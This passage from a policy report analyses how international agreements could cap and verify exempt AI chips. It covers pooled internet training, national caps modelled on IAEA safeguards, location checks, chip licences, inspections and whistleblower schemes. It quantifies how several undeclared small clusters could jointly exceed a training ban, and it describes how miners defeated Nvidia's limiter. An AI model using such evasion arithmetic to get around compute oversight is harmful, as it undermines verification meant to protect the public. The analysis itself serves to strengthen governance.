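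Memory is harder to get around, because each site normally has to hold a whole copy of the model. Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes in total, can train a model with about 80 billion parameters. Several sites can split a larger model between them, but they have to pass intermediate results back and forth throughout training. The company Pluralis Research has compressed those results by a factor of up to 100. The approach lets consumer GPUs take part despite their small memories, and Pluralis has used a volunteer network to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

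### What people have trained this way

The table compares three models trained over the internet with three trained in ordinary data centres. The training totals use the usual approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Where developers trained it | Parameters | Training FLOP | MMLU score |
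|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, up to 20 sites with at least eight B200s each | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
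| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

The first two models trained over the internet were poor. INTELLECT-1 did worse than a smaller model from Meta, and the version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B did a little worse than K2 on some tests of common sense but otherwise matched it, and K2 took slightly more computing to train. The comparison is not controlled, because the developers used different training text and the Llama 2 models date from 2023. But it is good evidence that developers can now train a model of this size on pooled devices without ruining its performance.

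Pooling has also become more efficient. INTELLECT-1's sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging results, so they were computing 82 per cent of the time. Covenant-72B's sites trained for 20 minutes and exchanged results in 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5 per cent of the time, even though the model was seven times larger. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 17 in each round, and a program tested samples of their work to reject contributions that did not help.

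*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across its own data centres in four American regions, over connections of two to five gigabits a second. In separate tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 per cent for conventional training.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many devices because most of the work is running the model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to help improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated practice answers did four times as much computing as those that trained the model on them.

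All of these runs are small by commercial standards. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest internet runs at about a thousandth of the computing behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Even small organisations can do more with conventional methods. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes an open model that a team of ten began training in August 2026. It uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters at a time and will learn from 18 trillion fragments of text:

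6 × 23 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about five times Covenant-72B's total, and two and a half times what the MIRI draft would allow.

### How far could pooling grow?

The computing used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends lasted, but doubts that they will. The techniques look good enough to train much larger models. The difficulty is gathering enough chips, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford a data centre, which is more efficient.

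Epoch AI roughly estimates the upper limit on a training run using pooled devices by looking at two older networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training of GPT-4. The machines that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware would support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

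This is reassuring for an agreement that limits only the very largest models, but much less so for the MIRI draft, whose ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. A network with Folding@home's peak speed would pass that threshold in five days, or in about a month if training were six times less efficient because copies of the model drifted apart. The draft would also hold back the most advanced models, making it easier for models trained over the internet to catch up.

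A group planning a banned run could not recruit thousands of strangers to a public network without attracting attention. Folding@home had to advertise for volunteers, and Covenant-72B's participants registered on a public blockchain. A government or company that already owns many small clusters is the more serious concern, because it would not need to recruit anyone.

### Eight exempt clusters

If one exempt cluster needs two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, *N* clusters working at efficiency *e* need:

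2 ÷ (N × e) years

An efficiency of 0.6 is reasonable for eight clusters. Epoch AI's estimate of the loss from drifting copies gives 1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67, and computing for 94.5 per cent of the time, as Covenant-72B's sites did, lowers this to 0.63. With *e* rounded down to 0.6:

2 ÷ (8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

The same 128 H100s in one building would take three months, but their owner would have to declare them. Splitting them up adds only two months. The eight clusters could also exceed the draft's 10²³ FLOP limit on further training of an existing model in about 15 days.

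These times are based on MIRI's assumption that chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed. At the slower rate that Swiss universities achieved with Apertus, the eight clusters would need about 15 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding clusters would shorten that time.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models the problem in more detail and finds that small undeclared clusters could together exceed the training limits in existing laws and proposed agreements. Rahman works at MIRI, which wrote the draft, so this is internal criticism. The results extrapolate well beyond any published training run and are less certain for larger runs.

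The draft treats chips networked to run workloads together as one cluster, so pooling exempt devices would already break its rules. But its bandwidth test of 25 gigabits a second would probably miss pooled devices. Google's regions used two to five gigabits a second, and Covenant-72B's sites needed no more than half a gigabit a second each. Inspectors also do not visit exempt clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2024 that distributed training might make it necessary to monitor even relatively small data centres.

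Banks face a similar problem, called structuring. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a large deposit into several smaller ones. This splitting is a crime even if the money was legally earned, and banks must add up a customer's cash transactions over a day. Rahman suggests that investigators could look for split purchases of AI hardware in a similar way.

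The draft already bans breaking up a covered cluster to escape the rules, but it has no equivalent of the bank's daily total. Sellers and cloud companies could add up each customer's chips, though each would see only its own sales. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a customer refused by one cloud provider can divide the work among several. The companies would therefore have to share records. Even then, customer totals would not catch a pool like Covenant-72B's, where dozens of owners contributed their own machines. Inspectors would have to add up the computing that went into the model.

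### Why limit memory as well?

The MIRI draft originally measured clusters only by their computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so an owner could stay under the limit and still hold a very large model at each site. For example, the computing limit alone would exempt 106 H20s, which together have about eight times the memory of 16 H100s.

Extra memory makes pooling more effective because a site that can hold a large model does not have to split it with others. If memory is scarce, the owner has two unattractive choices:

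- **Train a smaller model for longer.** This uses computing inefficiently, because beyond a certain point a small model gains little from more text.
- **Split a large model across sites.** The sites then have to exchange intermediate results throughout training, and compressing those results lowers the model's quality.

Rahman therefore proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, equal to that of 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues have since added it to the draft. Rahman estimates that it would force anyone training a 10²⁵ FLOP model on pooled devices to run about five times as many sites to reach the same quality. More sites would involve more staff, suppliers and landlords who might report something odd.

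The limits make pooling harder but don't prevent it. A cluster of sixteen H100s is within both limits, and the five-month calculation above uses clusters of that size. The smallest sites Covenant-72B allowed, with eight B200s each, would have slightly exceeded both limits, but INTELLECT-1's sites of eight H100s were well under them.

Rahman expects the memory limit to impose little burden on other users. That seems too optimistic, given the academic clusters in Graz and Sydney that only the memory limit would cover. Negotiators may still decide that the protection is worth the paperwork.

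### How nuclear inspectors cap exemptions

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same weakness since the 1970s. Through its safeguards system, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Tracking every gram would be pointless, so paragraphs 36 to 38 of its 1972 model agreement, INFCIRC/153, allow exemptions.

Under paragraph 36, a country can ask the agency to exempt gram quantities in measuring instruments, recoverable material in non-nuclear products, and plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, which gives off too much heat to be practical in a bomb. The American version, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.26 Exemption from IAEA safeguards*, also applies the quantity limits in the country's safeguards agreements to material exempted on these grounds.

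Paragraph 37 lets a country exempt other material for any purpose, but caps the total it may have exempted at any time:

| Material | Cap for the whole country |
|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | 1 kilogram, after weighting |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5% enrichment | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% enrichment or below | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The weighting works like an H100-equivalent, because it converts materials of different usefulness into one unit. Plutonium counts in full. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment. Below 20 per cent, the multiplier is five times the square of the enrichment, so power-station fuel enriched to 4 per cent counts for very little:

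5 × 0.04² = 0.008

A country could therefore exempt 125 kilograms of that fuel before reaching its one-kilogram cap.

The cap is safe because it is well below the amount needed for a weapon. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark for a first bomb, and a country that secretly combined everything it had exempted would have one kilogram. Splitting the material among a hundred laboratories would not let the country exempt more, because the cap applies to its total.

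Under paragraph 38, if a country wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material, safeguards must apply to the exempt material again. The draft's rule on networked chips is similar, but the draft has no national cap. It limits the size of each exempt cluster but not how many a country can have, much as the Washington treaty did with cruisers.

### Could a country's exempt chips be capped?

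Rearranging the formula for pooled clusters shows how low a national cap would have to be. The table again assumes an efficiency of 0.6.

| Shortest acceptable time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Exempt clusters of 16 H100s | National cap in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.7 | 27 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 53 |
| 3 months | 13 | 213 |
| 1 month | 40 | 640 |

The larger caps could be somewhat higher in practice because efficiency falls as sites are added, but they would still be tiny. A cap of 53 would cover the University of Virginia's brain-research project, which has 36 GH200s, and very little else in the United States. A cap of 640 would cover about 18 such projects but leave inspectors only a month to notice a banned run.

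Chips also differ from plutonium in ways that weaken the comparison. Plutonium has to be in one place to become a bomb, so inspectors can look for it in a storeroom, but chips can work together from separate places, even across borders. A cap of 640 H100-equivalents in each of 190 countries would exempt about 120,000 worldwide. A bomb also needs as much plutonium now as it did in 1972, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given model. At the sixfold yearly rate, a cap of 53 would have to fall to about nine after a year.

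A national cap would also require a register of exempt chips. The IAEA knows what it has exempted because countries have to ask it for exemptions, but the MIRI draft doesn't require anyone to ask. A register seems feasible for data-centre chips, where a modest cap on registered clusters could replace the draft's unlimited number of unregistered ones. Universities and small companies would have to compete for places under the cap, and those without one would use monitored centres.

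Gaming cards could not fit under any cap of this kind, because only 126 RTX 5090s equal 53 H100-equivalents. An agreement would have to exempt cards in homes from the cap and accept some risk that people will pool them, though anyone pooling them on a large scale would have to recruit thousands of owners without the authorities hearing about it.

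## How could exempt hardware be checked after it is sold?

When a company sells a chip, it knows what the chip is and roughly who is buying it. An exemption granted at that moment rests on those two facts. A year later the owner may have added memory to the chip, wired it to 40 others or sold it abroad.

| Check | What it can show | What the owner gives up | Available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
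| Sales registry with resale reports | Who should have the chip | Name, address and purchases | Partly, through sellers' own records |
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where the chip is | The chip's general location | Yes, for some data-centre chips |
| Renewable licence on the chip | That the chip has stayed within an allowance | Control over whether the chip keeps working | No |
| Inspection of seals and cabling | How many chips are there and how they connect | Access to the room | Yes |
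| Declared workloads with partial re-running | What the chips computed | Code and data, at least to a trusted machine | Only in part |
| Whistleblower scheme | Whatever an insider knows | Certainty that staff will keep secrets | Yes, in other fields |

Checks that need people on site are ready to use, while most automated checks still need development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that most of the methods it reviews need years of research, but that physical access can often replace them. Other planners seem to agree, since seven of the eight plans for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare use on-site inspectors and only three use re-running.

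### Registries and resale reports

A chip registry would work much like a car registry. Each chip would have a serial number, and the buyer and seller would both report each sale. The registry would then show who is responsible for the chip, provided that every later owner reports honestly.

When only the manufacturer tracks its chips, a buyer it stops supplying can still get them from its other customers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under US investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. A registry with compulsory resale reports would have given the authorities a chance to notice those later sales. It might not have helped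 with the earlier ones, because Megaspeed was a Singapore company on paper and suppliers did not need a licence to ship to it.

Nvidia now requires companies that rent out its chips to hand over lists of their customers before it sells to them, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, which relays a report in The Information. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access also depends on knowing the customer, because an overseas data centre needs a licence if it supplies companies based in China with a total TPP above 12 million, or about 758 H100s. This threshold is 47 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

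A registry of gaming cards would gain tens of millions of entries a year, and private second-hand sales would soon make it inaccurate. It would also give the government a record of what people own at home, for little benefit. Requiring reports only for large orders would be cheaper and less intrusive.

### How a location check works

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so the time taken sets an upper limit on the distance:

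maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within three milliseconds is no more than 300 km away. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer.

The check fails if someone extracts the key, because a device in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart call key extraction the main security problem and think chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

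Location checks also suit export controls better than exemptions. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports secondhand a CSET estimate that they are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in. But an exemption for small clusters depends on how many chips are working together, and an owner could join two clusters in the same city without changing the result of the check. Location checks also can't show who is using a chip over the internet.

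Nvidia already has a version of this check. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, uses data from servers and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for non-American companies that rent out its chips. The software is free and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

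### The American bills and the objections to them

Eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The department could choose location signals, audits at the buyer's site or another method.

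The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). McGuire expects all three to pass by the end of the year. One advocate was more cautious, putting the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at no more than 65 per cent (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

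Even if it passes, the act will cover only chips that leave the United States. An AI agreement would also need checks on chips in American universities and data centres.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected to the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The claim that they are infeasible looks weak. Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it now sells its chips with similar software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks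 its own AI chips too.

The other objection is that location checks could make chips less secure. Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips, since a hacker might exploit any of them. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill's text rules out all three. That answers the objection to location checks, but it also means the act would not provide a basis for licences that can disable a chip.

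In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Fleet Intelligence's records feed audits by the US Commerce Department, so it is unlikely to reassure Beijing. A US-China agreement would need software that both countries could examine and an international body to receive the results.

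### Licences that run out

According to Reuters, Foster originally wanted to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The second capability would be harder to build.

One design gives the chip an allowance of computation. When the chip has used it up, it stops working until its owner loads a new licence. The authority signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip can verify the signature without going online.

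Ansari describes a version by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, so that anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat many of them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

Such a licence could limit pooling. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 16 H100s perform about 1.23 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days. Eight such clusters, working together at 60 per cent efficiency, would reach:

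8 × 0.6 × 1.23 × 10²³ ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

That is still below the draft's ban at 10²⁴, so inspectors could ask to see the clusters before renewing their licences. Licences that renewed automatically would not help inspectors check the hardware.

The main difficulty is time. Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing further research, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it. Putting it into enough chips would take another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Even if the computing needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, it would fall about 420-fold in five and a half years, and an exemption for 16 chips would be far too generous long before metering was in place.

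Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate secure processor that inspectors could attach to existing chips. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, not counting the time needed to attach it to millions of chips.

The H100 already has counters that record its operations and its traffic with other chips. They would be the cheapest starting point, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat.

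Somebody would also have to control the licences. If every licence needed both an American and a Chinese signature, either country could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign, but if one signature were enough, each country could license its own violations. A neutral body might issue the licences instead, though both governments would have to trust it with the power to switch off much of their computing.

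### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to control how people use gaming cards after sale. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many that gamers struggled to find any. In February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the mining of Ethereum, then the main currency mined on such cards, and roughly halved its speed. In May it added the limiter to newly made versions of several other cards. A year later, miners could mine at full speed on nearly all of them.

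The owners had physical possession of the cards, plenty of time, and money to gain by defeating the limiter. A company or government training a banned model would be in the same position. The limiter did not alert anyone when it stopped working, and Nvidia had already sold the cards.

Limiting AI training on gaming cards would be harder than limiting Ethereum mining. Mining was one specific calculation that bore little resemblance to running a game, whereas many games now use small AI models to sharpen their images. A limiter would have to block a large training run without slowing those models down.

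Nvidia's failure does not prove that every restriction will fail. The company was protecting the supply of a consumer product, and a limit built permanently into the circuits would be harder to remove. But an agreement should not depend on a limiter alone. If 16 exempt chips are acceptable only while their limiter works, negotiators should exempt fewer chips or inspect them often enough to notice when the limiter fails.

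### Seals, cables and surprise visits

Inspectors could start work as soon as an agreement took effect. According to Scher and Thiergart, they would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that no one removed any. They could also put numbered seals on cabinets and unused network sockets, and check that the cables matched a declared plan. These seals and cable checks are the natural way to enforce bandwidth limits on pods of inference chips.

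Ansari argues that AI hardware should be expected to reveal tampering rather than prevent it, because no device can resist a government with unlimited time and money. Nuclear inspectors apply the same standard when they use seals, which show that someone has opened a cabinet but don't keep it shut.

Inspectors can check seals and cables without reading any files, so the loss of privacy is moderate. A company may still not want outsiders to see how it has arranged its machines, and a military laboratory will want to escort the inspectors.

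The timing of an inspection matters more than its length. The Chip Security Act allows "periodic" audits, but Rehman objects that owners could move illegal equipment before a visit they expected. An exempt cluster is particularly easy to hide, because two servers with a total of 16 H100s fit in a van.

Random visits would work better. Suppose that every registered cluster has a one-in-twelve chance of a visit each month. Over the two years that a single cluster of 16 H100s would need for a banned run, the chance of at least one visit is:

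1 − (11/12)²⁴ ≈ 88 per cent

Eight pooled clusters need only five months, but inspectors have eight places to find them:

1 − (11/12)⁴⁰ ≈ 97 per cent

So pooling makes a violation faster but harder to hide, as long as the clusters are registered. The calculation assumes an inspector who arrives during the run would recognise it as a violation. Checking seals and cables might not reveal pooling over the internet, so the inspector would also need to see what the chips were doing.

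The cost would be considerable. A country with 5,000 exempt clusters would receive about 20 visits every working day.

### Declaring and re-running the work

Inspectors could ask the owner for a log of every job the chips have run. The owner would also save copies of the model at regular points during training. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of training, starting from one saved copy and checking that the result matched the next. Small differences would be normal, because chips do not always round numbers in the same order.

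The inspectors then add up the hours. If the honest jobs account for nearly all the time available, too little is left for a violation. How much they must account for depends on the cluster. For 300 H100s at the draft's assumed speed:

| Run the inspectors want to rule out | Time it would take | Share of a year | Random samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (must be reported) | 9.4 hours | 0.1 per cent | about 2,150 |
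| 10²⁴ FLOP (banned) | 39 days | 10.7 per cent | about 20 |

The figures in the last column hold only if the owner hid the run behind false log entries and re-running a false entry always exposes it. If each sample covered an hour of the cluster's work, ruling out a banned run would take about 20 hours of the cluster's computing time, a small fraction of its annual capacity. Ruling out an unreported smaller run would take about a quarter of that capacity. Re-running can therefore enforce the draft's ban on a campus cluster, but not its reporting threshold.

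Re-running the owner's code is the most intrusive check, because the code and data may be the owner's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart would do it in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak these secrets. They call this "a tall order", and no such data centre exists yet.

A less intrusive method is to infer what kind of work a machine is doing from its power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But the owners in those tests were not trying to fool the software, and Scher and Thiergart expect the method to be difficult to use against a government that was trying to.

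### Rewards for insiders

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower schemes to be effective, and note that such schemes have a strong precedent. Whistleblowers can also reveal things that no instrument can, such as a plan to split a training run among several exempt clusters. One drawback is that disgruntled employees can report honest owners.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report breaches of chip export controls 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. The United States already has a similar reward scheme for people who report securities fraud. The bill is not one of the three that Scott agreed to attach to the defence bill.

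Rewards for whistleblowers would work best where several people know what is happening and can safely report it. A secret government project is harder because its staff might be imprisoned for reporting it, so an agreement would have to let them report directly to an international body and leave the country.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that one failure would not ruin the whole system. One layer uses security features in the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has had little testing. The system is designed for sites with thousands of high-end chips, so it would suit a large inference centre much better than a cluster of 16 chips.

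### Which checks suit which owners?

Inspectors can hardly visit homes to look at graphics cards, because most countries protect homes from searches without good reason, and owning a gaming card is not one. Reports of large orders would catch some hoarders, and electricity meters might catch others. At their rated 575 watts, the 38 RTX 5090s needed to exceed the MIRI limit would use almost 16,000 kilowatt-hours if run constantly for a month, more than 15 times as much as an average American household. A cryptocurrency miner's electricity use would look the same, so inspectors should ask about a high bill before they search a home. Neither method would reveal a thousand people with one card each who had agreed to train a model together.

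A campus cluster is much easier to check. It stays in one place, several people run it, and its scheduling software usually records who used which chips and for how long. For small clusters, a register entry, random visits and a right to see those records would probably be enough. Larger ones would also need computations to be re-run. Hospitals and defence laboratories would need special arrangements for confidential data, such as using inspectors with security clearance or re-running computations on the owner's premises.

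Inspectors could watch an inference centre continuously, using cameras and meters on its power and network lines. The centre runs the same finished models all day, so its work is fairly regular and inspectors would have a stable pattern to compare against. The meters should measure how much data passes without reading it, since the traffic includes customers' private conversations. Scher and Thiergart also suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters from leaving the building. This would all cost too much for a single pod in a hospital, so inspectors could treat the pod like a small campus cluster.

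### What should end an exemption?

An agreement should specify in advance which events end an exemption, so that inspectors do not have to prove what the owner intended.

| Event | What happens to the chips | How they could become exempt again |
|---|---|---|
| The owner networks them with others and exceeds the limit | The whole group counts as a covered cluster at once | Inspectors confirm that the owner has separated them |
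| The owner adds memory, removes a limiter or breaks a seal | They count from that day | Inspectors test or reseal them |
| The owner sells them | The exemption ends on transfer | The buyer registers them and qualifies separately |
| The owner refuses a check | They count after a short grace period | The owner accepts the check |

The rule on networking follows the nuclear safeguards rule on mixing exempt and safeguarded material. It should cover chips pooled over the internet as well as chips cabled together in one room. The rule on resale would need an exception for single gaming cards, or anyone who resold one would have to file a report.

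Chips should lose an exemption immediately but regain it only after a check. Otherwise an owner could remove a limiter, finish a training run and put the limiter back before anyone inspected the chips. START I applied a similar rule to bombers.

Some failures will be innocent. A flood may break a seal, or a network fault may stop a chip from answering a location check. A grace period would allow for this, but it should be shorter than the time the chips would need to do something serious. For 16 H100s it could be almost a week, because they need slightly longer than that to reach the draft's reporting threshold. For 300 it would have to be only hours.

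The refusal rule should also apply when a government stops inspections throughout its territory. New START had no such rule, so the converted American submarine tubes stayed out of the count after inspections stopped. If exempt chips counted whenever inspectors could not reach them, a government that blocked inspections would move closer to a violation, and the other side would not have to prove cheating.
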